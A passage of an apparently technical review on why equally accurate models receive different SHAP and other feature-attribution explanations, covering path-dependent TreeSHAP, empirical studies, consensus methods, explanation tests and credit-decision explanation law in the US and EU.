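| none | 1.740 | 1.740 | 1.740 |
| x₁ only | 1.350 | 1.567 | 1.350 |
| x₂ only | 1.591 | 1.400 | 1.400 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions for tree 1 are

φ₁ = ½(1.350 − 1.740) + ½(1 − 1.591) ≈ −0.490

φ₂ = ½(1.591 − 1.740) + ½(1 − 1.350) ≈ −0.250

and the same calculation with the other columns gives

| | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree 1 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
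| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree 2 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal SHAP, both trees | −0.395 | −0.345 |

x₁ comes first for tree 1 and x₂ for tree 2 when the features are ranked by size. x₂ comes first for tree 1 and x₁ for tree 2 when they are ranked from the highest signed value to the lowest, as in the original paper. Either way, the order reverses between the two trees for every case in this region, which is 27% of the data.

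A training procedure could easily produce either tree. Such procedures usually split first on the feature that leaves the least variance in the outcome within the branches. Splitting first on x₂ leaves a variance of 0.160, and splitting first on x₁ leaves 0.158, so a slightly different sample of training cases could change the choice.

### Why the order of the splits matters

*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) traces the error to an assumption of independence. When the algorithm averages over a split, it weights each branch by its share of all the training cases that reach the split, and ignores the known values of features that the tree tests further down. When x₁ is known to be negative, it gives the x₂-negative branch in tree 1 a weight of 34%, although 55% of cases with a negative x₁ have a negative x₂. In tree 2, it follows the branch for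 negative x₁ before it reaches x₂, so it uses the correct 55%. But when only x₂ is known, it makes the corresponding error with x₁ in tree 2.

Each tree therefore mixes the two kinds of SHAP. If a feature's exact value gives no information beyond its sign, tree 1 uses the marginal average for x₁ alone and the conditional average for x₂ alone, while tree 2 does the opposite. The order of the splits determines which average each feature gets.

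If the features are independent, this problem disappears, apart from sampling error. But *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows that attributions from a variant called "eject" TreeSHAP can still depend on the tree's structure. This variant stops at the first split on an absent feature and uses the average outcome there. In the paper's example, changing the order of the splits swaps the attributions of the two features.

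Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give a more extreme pair of trees. Both output 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both features are low in 20% of cases and high in 60%, and each of the two mixed combinations accounts for 10%. The average output is 7. For a case with both features low, the attributions must add up to 3:

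| | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₁ first | +4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₂ first | −1.25 | +4.25 |
| Marginal SHAP, both trees | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The function treats the two features alike, and so does marginal SHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives them opposite signs, and reversing the order of the splits reverses the signs. Liu and colleagues proved that more data does not remove the error. As the number of cases grows, the value for x₁ in the first tree converges to 4.25 instead of 1.5.

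### How far this affects real models

Liu and colleagues also measured the difference between the two rules on 96 datasets. For each, they trained a boosted-tree model and split its predictions into effects of single features and effects of combinations. They then compared the average sizes of these effects under the path-dependent rule with those from marginal averages over the full background data. The sizes differed by more than 30% on 33 datasets. When they instead used marginal averages over only 100 background rows, the sizes differed from the full-data results by that much on nine datasets.

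These figures compare two rules applied to one model, so they do not show how often equivalent models receive different explanations. But the errors can change how a user interprets a model. In census data on income, the marginal calculation gave a slightly positive combined effect of age and family role for husbands of prime working age, and an effect close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The path-dependent rule gave zero for both.

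Users may get path-dependent values without choosing them. Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM use this version, and it is also the default in the source code of shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values. The SHAP package's documentation lists "auto" as the default for its tree explainer. Background data are required for the package's marginal option, called "interventional", and optional for the path-dependent one, which uses the counts stored in the tree, so a user who supplies none should expect path-dependent values.

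The stored counts are sometimes enough to calculate marginal SHAP exactly for the training data. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives a formula for symmetric trees, which make the same test at every node on a level and are the standard kind in the CatBoost library. Tree 2 in the example above is symmetric, and the shares in its four leaves (33%, 27%, 1% and 39%) are enough to calculate the marginal averages. Tree 1 combines the 33% and the 1% in a single leaf, so its counts don't show how many cases have a negative x₁, and a user has to supply background data to calculate its marginal SHAP.

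## What experiments on equally accurate models found

Researchers have trained groups of similar models and compared the explanations for the same cases. Most of these studies matched the models only on accuracy or on the label, so the models computed different functions and their attributions could differ. The experiments show how much the attributions differ and which training choices affect them most.

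### Retraining a network with a new seed

A neural network starts from random weights and processes the training cases in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step of training. A random seed fixes all these choices. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed examined how much these choices affect explanations.

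The main experiment used 77,483 chest X-rays, some of which showed oedema, a build-up of fluid. The same image network was trained several times with different random seeds. The resulting networks were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but two of them could still make different predictions for the same patient.

Watson and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess, from the SHAP values for an image, which of two networks the values described. They defined consistency as 100% if the classifier did no better than a coin toss and 0% if it was always right. Consistency averaged 33% for the X-ray networks, which means the classifier guessed correctly about 83% of the time. They tested the effect of changing the order of the training images only with Integrated Gradients. Consistency with that method was 12% when the order changed and 20% when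 the seed changed.

Consistency can be low even when two explanations are nearly identical. Suppose two networks always receive the same attributions except for one pixel, which gets 0.01 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. The classifier could always tell them apart, so consistency would be 0%, although a doctor would see no difference. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, where memorising noise can raise accuracy and so lower consistency. Their pictures of three X-rays are more direct evidence that the explanations differed, because they show attributions changing in the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

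On a dataset of handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues found consistency below 10% for every single network they tested, but 94% for a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. They conclude that SVMs are immune to the problem. But the training problem for an SVM has essentially one best solution, whatever the seed or the order of the data, so they were probably comparing near-copies of one model. The result shows that their measure can detect agreement, but not that explanations would agree for SVMs with different functions.

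They also found that the inner layers of their digit networks differed much more between seeds than the final layer did, and they attributed the inconsistent explanations to these inner layers. But a difference between inner layers can affect model-agnostic SHAP values only if it changes the function the network computes.

### What applicants would be told

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, from the same year, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured how often the explanation a person receives would change if a company switched to an equally good model. They used three datasets, one each on missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) and car-insurance claims.

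The study formed two groups of models for each dataset. The first contained 100 models with the best-performing design, which differed only in their seeds. The second contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which were logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network with many different settings. The study ranked the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad risk a higher score than a randomly chosen good one.

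Brunet and colleagues used marginal SHAP to explain the models' predictions for 1,000 people. They used the same 100 background rows and the same random draws for every model, so two models that computed the same function would have received identical explanations. Otherwise, different background rows alone could have changed which features ranked highest.

The table shows how often the explanations for the same person conflicted between two models from a group. The top three features also count as different when they are the same features but one has the opposite sign. A reversed sign means that a feature in either model's top five raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

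| | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three, seeds only | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different top three, mixed models | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Reversed sign, seeds only | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Reversed sign, mixed models | 55% | 29% | 24% |

A new seed often changed which features came first, but it rarely reversed the sign of an important feature. Reversals were much more common in the mixed groups. Those models differed in type and settings, and in their training data, because each seed split the data differently. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

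Some of the conflicting explanations accompanied conflicting decisions. When Brunet and colleagues set the threshold to accept half of the applicants, two models made different decisions for 4% to 13% of applicants. On the credit-card and insurance data, how much the models disagreed over the predicted probability was only weakly related to how much they agreed on the top five features, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations agreed less when predictions were more uncertain, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.58.

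Brunet and colleagues also worked out when signs can reverse in a linear model. They considered every model whose error exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than ε, and calculated the range of values a coefficient can take. Take two features with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. Without a penalty on the coefficients, each coefficient can differ from its best value by up to

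√(ε / (1 − r²))

With ε = 0.01, a coefficient can move from its best value by up to 0.10 if the features are independent and by up to 0.71 if their correlation is 0.99. A feature whose best coefficient is 0.5 therefore keeps its sign when the features are independent, but at a correlation of 0.99 it can have a negative coefficient in a model that is almost as good. Its marginal SHAP value then changes sign too. This can happen because shifting weight between correlated features has little effect on the model's scores.

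### Networks with almost the same outputs

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, matched their models more closely. They trained 20 networks to classify news articles and 100 on each of three tables of data about dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals. Networks for the same dataset saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

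The networks gave nearly, but not exactly, the same scores on real, held-out cases. The average distance between their predicted probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.032, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The researchers then compared explanations only where both networks chose the same label.

The five explanation methods tested included Kernel SHAP and LIME. With most of them, the distance between two networks' explanations varied widely from pair to pair. The amount of disagreement also depended heavily on the measure used. On tabular data, for example, gradient methods gave similar numbers for different networks, but measures based on the top features still showed a lot of disagreement.

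Kernel SHAP and LIME replaced absent features with zeros, so their explanations depended on the networks' outputs for artificial inputs that mixed real values with zeros. The networks scored similarly on real cases, but training did not push them toward similar outputs on these mixtures. This is probably one reason the explanations disagreed, although Müller and colleagues did not measure how much the networks' outputs differed on the artificial inputs.

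The SHAP and LIME results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, when distances between attributions exceeded 1, the researchers divided all the distances by the largest one observed. The graphs therefore show how much distances varied between pairs of networks, but not how large they were. Second, Kernel SHAP was noisy. For the news articles, two runs on the same network with 300 samples gave attributions 0.95 apart on average, compared with 0.01 for LIME, so some of the apparent differences between networks on this dataset could be noise. With only 25 samples, the default in the software they used, repeated runs of Kernel SHAP gave attributions tens of thousands apart on three of the four datasets.

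### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A change of seed can alter a network's starting weights, the order of its training data and its dropout choices all at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* varied each of these alone in three groups of 100 networks, and all three together in a fourth group. The experiments used three tables of data (spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms) and two collections of images.

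The researchers selected networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, with margins ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They compared explanations only when two networks predicted the same class, and measured how much the features with the highest attributions overlapped, using cutoffs from the top 5% to the top 25%. The four attribution methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which covers part of the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation. SHAP and LIME were not tested.

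Explanations generally overlapped least when networks had different starting weights. They overlapped more when networks differed only in data order or only in dropout. When all three differed, the overlap was similar to when only the starting weights did. This pattern was clear on the tabular data and weaker on the images. It was similar for all four explanation methods, so it can't be due only to relevance propagation, which can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

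All the networks in the data-order and dropout groups began from the same set of starting weights. The experiment did not test whether a different set would have made these groups more or less varied.

A larger Rashomon set did not mean less agreement between explanations. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, because it made accuracy vary most, yet the explanations of these networks also varied most. On the images, relaxing the tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed how much their explanations overlapped. An analyst therefore can't use the number of good models to infer how much their explanations vary, and has to compare the explanations themselves.

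Longer lists of features don't raise the average overlap expected by chance, because overlap is measured as the share of the list that matches. Two random lists of the top 10% share 10% of their entries on average, whether they contain three features or 300. This counts against the paper's suggestion that overlap may be higher on images partly because their lists, at about 300 features, make accidental matches more likely.

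### Trees and linear models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* goes further than these studies by claiming that the type of model largely determines the explanation. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent, such as all linear functions.

The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. It then selected the test cases that all five models gave the same label, which were 68% of test cases on average. It used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the attributions for each pair of models. The correlation is 1 if both explanations put the features in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

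Ten pairs of models for each case gave 93,510 comparisons. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. The averages for each pair were:

| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| LightGBM | | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
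| CatBoost | | | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.40 |

The study examined 200 people in the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income, to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label. The top three features in the two models' explanations differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost's explanations usually emphasised marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression usually emphasised education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore be more likely to investigate the logistic regression model.

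The other example uses the COMPAS data on rearrest. For defendants whom both models labelled high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the XGBoost model (38%) and age in the logistic regression model (42%). The study describes both explanations as mathematically correct, which they can be for the same reason as the two scorecards in the previous section.

### How well the models were matched

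The study calls its models "prediction-equivalent", but it matched only their labels, so nothing requires their SHAP values to agree.

The models also differed in accuracy, averaging 0.827 for XGBoost and 0.792 for logistic regression. The study places all five in one Rashomon set without stating the tolerance. The accuracies it lists for individual datasets average about 0.90, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.827 for the best model.

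Using different SHAP algorithms could have added to the gap. The tree explanations may have used path-dependent averages and log-odds, while the logistic regression explanations may have used marginal averages and probabilities. The paper doesn't state the output scale or the background data, so a reader can't tell whether these matched across models. Sampling noise is a less likely cause, because the variance between repeated Kernel SHAP runs was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models.

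The study repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME. The average correlation was 0.658 for two tree models and 0.580 for a tree and a linear model. This gap of 0.078 was less than a third of the gap with SHAP. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear surrogates. It could also be smaller because LIME uses the same procedure for both types of model, and the experiment can't show which reason is correct.

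The rank correlation also depends heavily on unimportant features. Features that a tree model doesn't use have an attribution of zero, while in logistic regression the same features usually have small positive or negative attributions. In one dataset with 856 features, two explanations could share their ten most important features and still have a low correlation because they order the other 846 differently.

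Comparing top features avoids this problem but weakens the case that model type is decisive. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of all pairs and 87.6% of tree–linear pairs. Six of every ten pairs were tree–tree, so about 70% of those must have differed too. In a further experiment, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely above the 0.53 for pairs of a linear model and a tree model. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't fit neatly with its account.

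### A model compared with its own copy

The paper's central evidence is a smaller test on 20 datasets, with the same training and test split for every model. The correlation between explanations was exactly 1.000 for two XGBoost models with different seeds and 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper attributes all of the gap to model type and none to training randomness.

But a new seed probably had no effect on XGBoost here, so the perfect agreement came from comparing a model with its copy. The study used default settings, and according to XGBoost's documentation, each tree then uses all rows and features. Nothing is sampled at random, so a new seed returns the same model. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions slight differences between runs, but attributes them to rounding and parallel computing. The main experiment's 0.676 is a better baseline for agreement between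 tree models.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which nearby object caused a car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it slow down. They used 2,131 scenes from real drives. One group contained 100 boosted-tree models, built with LightGBM, that sampled rows and features at random and performed within 2% of each other. The other contained the best 32 of 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together.

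The researchers ranked about 40 features by the size of their SHAP values in each model and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed. W is 1 if all the models give the same ranking.

| | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For 100 models, a W of 0.32 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.31 between pairs. So models of the same type, trained on the same data with similar accuracy, can have quite different explanations. The figures for all predictions seem to include scenes in which the models chose different objects, so the explanations were not always for the same prediction. The figure of 0.40 for correct predictions is a fairer measure for the trees.

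The graph networks hardly agreed, since a W of 0.07 for 32 models corresponds to an average correlation of 0.04. The rise to 0.14 for correct predictions may not reflect more agreement. Random rankings from m models give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.03 for 32 models but 0.14 for seven, so W would be higher by chance if only a few networks were right about a scene. If only one was right, W would be 1, which may explain why the highest value for correct predictions was 1.00.

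Spieker and colleagues found it reassuring that the trees agreed better on the most important features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, but these values are weak evidence of agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the version they cite assumes that two models would agree by chance on half of the features. Two random rankings of 42 features would agree on far more than half, because most features would be outside the top few in both. Such rankings would have a kappa of 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five.

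### What the theorem assumes

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also offers a theorem for cases where the true relationship contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Tree models can learn an interaction and linear models can't. The paper concludes that tree models must agree with each other more than with linear models, and that more data will not close the gap.

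One step in the proof undermines this conclusion. To show that the explanations of two tree models converge, the paper argues that models with the same predictions have the same average outputs for every coalition, and so the same SHAP values. This is true when the models' scores match, but the paper matches their labels. The argument doesn't depend on the models being trees, so if matching labels were enough, the explanations of a tree model and a linear model that always agree on the label would converge too.

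An interaction also doesn't guarantee a different ranking. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A tree can compute this exactly, and the best linear approximation is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, both models give a positive label only to (1, 1). Their SHAP values are:

| Case | Tree model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
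| (1, 1) | +0.375, +0.375 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| (1, 0) | +0.125, −0.375 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | −0.375, +0.125 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| (0, 0) | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The models agree on every label and the interaction is strong, but the features rank in the same order in every case, and only the sizes of their attributions differ.

Trees and linear models that predict the same label still often have different SHAP rankings, but the size of the difference under matched settings is unknown. If a tree model learns an interaction, a linear model can't reproduce its function, so their attributions must differ for some inputs. The experiments also give some support for a gap, which was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets and hardly changed between seeds. Six versions of linear models agreed with each other (0.76 to 0.83) much more than with trees (0.39 to 0.47).

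### Which causes are established

The best-established reason that equally accurate models receive different explanations is that they compute different functions. Brunet and colleagues used the same background rows and random draws for every model, so every difference they found must come from models giving different scores to some of the inputs that SHAP used. But they did not establish whether those inputs were mainly real applicants or artificial combinations of features. If models score real applicants differently, decisions about those applicants could change, whereas differences on impossible combinations could affect only the explanations.

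Randomness in training is also known to cause different explanations, at least for neural networks, where starting weights seem to matter more than data order or dropout. It can affect boosted trees too, but only if their training uses random sampling.

The evidence that correlated features make explanations differ is mainly mathematical. Brunet and colleagues proved that correlated features widen the range of coefficients in good linear models, and examples from Miroshnikov and colleagues show that models with nearly identical scores can have very different marginal SHAP values. But none of the experiments varied the correlation while keeping everything else fixed, so they don't show how much of the disagreement in real models comes from correlation.

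The type of model plausibly has its own effect on the explanations, because some types can't represent interactions, but the experiments have not isolated it. A clearer test would compare trees and linear models that give nearly the same score to each case, using the same SHAP algorithm, output scale and background sample for both.

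## Giving reasons when equally accurate models disagree

A lender using either of the two scorecards compared earlier would refuse the loan applicant. Under the first scorecard, the main reason would be her late payment, and under the second, it would be her credit use. If the refusal letter gives only the main reason, the reason she receives depends on which scorecard the lender happened to adopt.

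The applicant may want to know why the lender's model rejected her application. That question has an answer even if many other models would have rejected it for other reasons, because the lender used only one model. She may instead want to know what the data show about borrowers like her, such as whether late payments or heavy credit use is the stronger sign of risk. One model's attributions can't answer this question when other models fit the data equally well but rank the features differently.

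Comparing several models helps answer the question about the data, but a lender that used such a comparison to explain its own decision could mislead the applicant.

### Reporting only what the good models agree on

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting only statements that hold for every model whose error is below a chosen limit. They first check that all these models agree on whether the prediction for the case is above or below the average. They keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in every model, and they rank one feature above another only if every model does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features remain unranked.

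If the two scorecards were the only good models, the applicant's report would show that all five features raise her score and that her late payment and credit use matter more than the other three, but it would not rank those two against each other.

Averaging explanations across models can hide such a disagreement. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features played identical roles. Four ranked the second feature higher, but the other network, which was the second most accurate, ranked the first feature higher. Averaging either the attributions or the ranks put the second feature above the first. The consensus method left the two features unranked relative to each other.

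Nobody can check every good model one by one. For linear models, however, the range of coefficients that Brunet and colleagues calculated also gives the range of each attribution. Take the earlier example of two features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose the best model gives them coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5. For a case where both features equal 1, those are also the SHAP values. The table covers all linear models whose mean squared error is within 0.01 of the lowest possible:

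| Correlation between the features | Each attribution can move by | The gap of 0.3 can move by | What all the models agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | both are positive, and the first is larger |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.45 | both are positive |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.41 | the first is positive |

For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made of at least m of them, choosing m to keep the error within the limit. A feature's lowest possible attribution is the average of its m lowest attributions from single trees.

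They also fitted models to the scores that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, gave to defendants in Florida. They compared two of these defendants. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain the younger man's higher score. Among models with a loss at most 2% above the minimum, some gave race the opposite sign, but his age was the most important factor in all of them. These results reveal little about COMPAS itself, because the fitted models used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137.

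A looser limit on error includes more models, and fewer statements hold for all of them, so the results depend on the limit the user chooses. The method also works only for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, and it checks one type at a time. A statement that holds for every random forest within the limit could therefore be false for an equally accurate neural network.

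### Sampling a small, varied set of models

Another approach works with any type of model but gives up the guarantee. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Deng and Barnard, AISTATS 2026) looks for a few good models whose feature importances differ as much as possible. The procedure, as described in an earlier version (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), starts from one trained model and creates variants by rescaling or shifting a feature's values before they reach that model. It keeps the variants whose error stays within the tolerance, measures how much each variant's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled across the dataset, and records the range of results for each feature.

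In tests on one artificial problem and five real datasets, these ranges were at least as wide as those from exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. One of the exhaustive methods, TreeFARMS, lists every near-optimal small decision tree.

A sample that gives a wide range can still miss good models. If the original model ignores a feature, every variant made by rescaling or shifting ignores it too. For example, if x₂ exactly duplicates x₁ in the data and the original model is x₁, this procedure would never find the equally accurate model x₂. A sample can therefore prove that good models disagree, but not that they agree. The shuffling scores also describe a whole dataset, so they don't explain why one applicant was refused.

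### A reliability score for one case

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a score for how closely different models' explanations of a single case agree. An analyst takes several models that give the case the same label, calculates the rank correlation between the SHAP values of each pair, and averages the results. The paper recommends reporting an explanation with confidence if the average is above 0.7, treating it as tentative if the average is between 0.5 and 0.7, and treating no single explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5.

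To test the score, the study calculated it from four of its five models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when the score was below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether a similar model's explanation will agree. The paper calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees and warns that the thresholds may not suit other data. A lender also needs several trained models to use it.

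The score depends on which models are compared. The mean of the study's pairwise averages is 0.56 for all five models and 0.66 without the logistic regression. Adding copies of a model also raises the score. If two models have a correlation of 0.4, an exact copy of one of them raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, which moves the case out of the lowest band.

The paper's worked example seems to contain an error. It lists the SHAP weights of one defendant's features for XGBoost and logistic regression, and reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between them. The correlation between the listed weights is 0.66 if a feature missing from one list counts as zero.

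The paper concludes that no model's explanation should be reported as the official reason in this case, and suggests sending the case to human review. Review may be wise, since the data support several accounts. But if one model made the decision, disagreement from other models doesn't make its explanation false, and the defendant still has an interest in hearing it.

### Checking an explanation against real cases

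An explanation can also be wrong about the model it explains. Many tests for this compare the explanation with one assumed to be correct, which is seldom available for a complex model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called AXE that doesn't need one. AXE takes the few features an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases in the dataset most similar to the explained case on those features alone. It then uses the labels the model gave those cases to predict the label it gave the explained case. The score is the share of correct predictions over the whole dataset.

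AXE uses only real cases, so it resists a trick that defeats SHAP and LIME. Someone can build a model that decides real cases by sex or race but uses a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests AXE on ten such set-ups, built from one lending dataset and two crime datasets. For a lending model designed to fool LIME, AXE gave the explanation naming the protected feature 1.00 and the one naming the harmless feature 0.68. It scored the true explanation higher in all ten set-ups. Of two older tests that alter inputs and measure the change in output, one failed in three set-ups and the other in seven.

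AXE gives higher scores to explanations that name features that predict the model's label, whether or not the model uses those features. If a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is a duplicate of x₁, an explanation that names only x₂ would score as well as one that names x₁. The researchers' claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is therefore too strong when another feature is a close substitute for the protected one. AXE also ignores signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation would not change its score.

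Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests of explanations conflict because a list of important features can mean two things: that the output would change without those features, or that those features alone are enough to produce it. For example, a model might add a penalty when an applicant has either of two problems. If an applicant has both, each problem is enough for the penalty, but removing only one changes nothing. A test therefore has to check the claim that users will take from the explanation.

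No such test can choose between the two scorecards' reasons for refusing the applicant, since each is correct for its own card.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start. If the lender does this, applicants can see from the scorecard why the model rejected them.

But both cards in the example are readable and still give different reasons. Laberge and colleagues found the same with real data on house prices, most of which were between $50,000 and $500,000. They used additive models, in which each feature contributes separately through a curve that anyone can plot, and accepted those whose error was at most $200 above the lowest. In the best model, having no garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house, but in some other accepted models it raised the price. The researchers expected strongly correlated features to make such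 disagreements worse, and had already removed those features.

Small decision trees can have the same problem. McTavish and colleagues found that near-optimal trees often compute different functions. A readable model shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but a reader who treats this as a finding about borrowers or defendants makes the same mistake as someone who reads SHAP values that way.

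Developers can train a language model so that its outputs can be explained in terms of concepts chosen in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled training text with them. A layer near the model's output splits the score of each possible token exactly into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. The model also learns to represent "no information" at a position in the text, so removing a word to test its effect doesn't create an unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results came within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

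If developers kept the same concepts and layer in every training run, explanations from different runs would be easier to compare because they would use the same terms. The runs could still give those concepts different weights for the same output. The exact sum also doesn't show how the earlier layers computed each concept, and Lobet and Chiaromonte's PiNets have the same limitation.

### What the law requires

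In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, says in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. As Shanklin and colleagues report, the interpretation also forbids leaving out any principal reason. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but lenders must still give reasons.

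This duty concerns the model the lender used, so the lender cannot meet it by giving only the reasons on which good models agree. If those models disagreed about whether a late payment helps or hurts an applicant, the method of Laberge and colleagues would leave the late payment out of the explanation. But if the late payment was the main reason for the refusal under the lender's own model, the lender would still have to list it.

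The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who passed narrowly. On a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants ranks the factors in the same order as marginal SHAP with those applicants as the background.

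The two methods can produce different reasons from the same scorecard. Suppose everyone who narrowly passes the first scorecard has 9 points, is under 52 and has fewer than eight accounts. Four in five of them have paid late, use 10% of their credit and have a home loan. The rest have never paid late, use 90% of their credit and have no home loan. The applicant has 3.4 points more than this group's average for credit use, but only 1.8 more for the late payment. Comparing her with this group would make credit use the main reason in her letter, whereas comparing her with the average borrower makes it the late payment.

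For more complex models, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features, using single-baseline SHAP to compare the applicant with an approved profile, and reporting the groups with the largest attributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure can leave out a useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting a mistake in the applicant's recorded credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter.

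Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. In the earlier example of a penalty for either of two problems, this method would attribute no effect to either problem. The US rules don't settle how to treat such joint effects.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, by researchers at the lender Discover, cites the duty to give reasons as a motive for studying attributions. Its two equivalent trees show that a lender using path-dependent TreeSHAP could change the main reason given to an applicant just by reordering a tree's splits.

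The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile-phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by running its model on the changed data, but SHAP values don't generally show it.

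Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them rests on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it is less clear whether the right itself is delayed.

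None of these laws requires SHAP or a comparison with other models. A lender that trained ten equally accurate models and used one has to explain only that one to the applicant.
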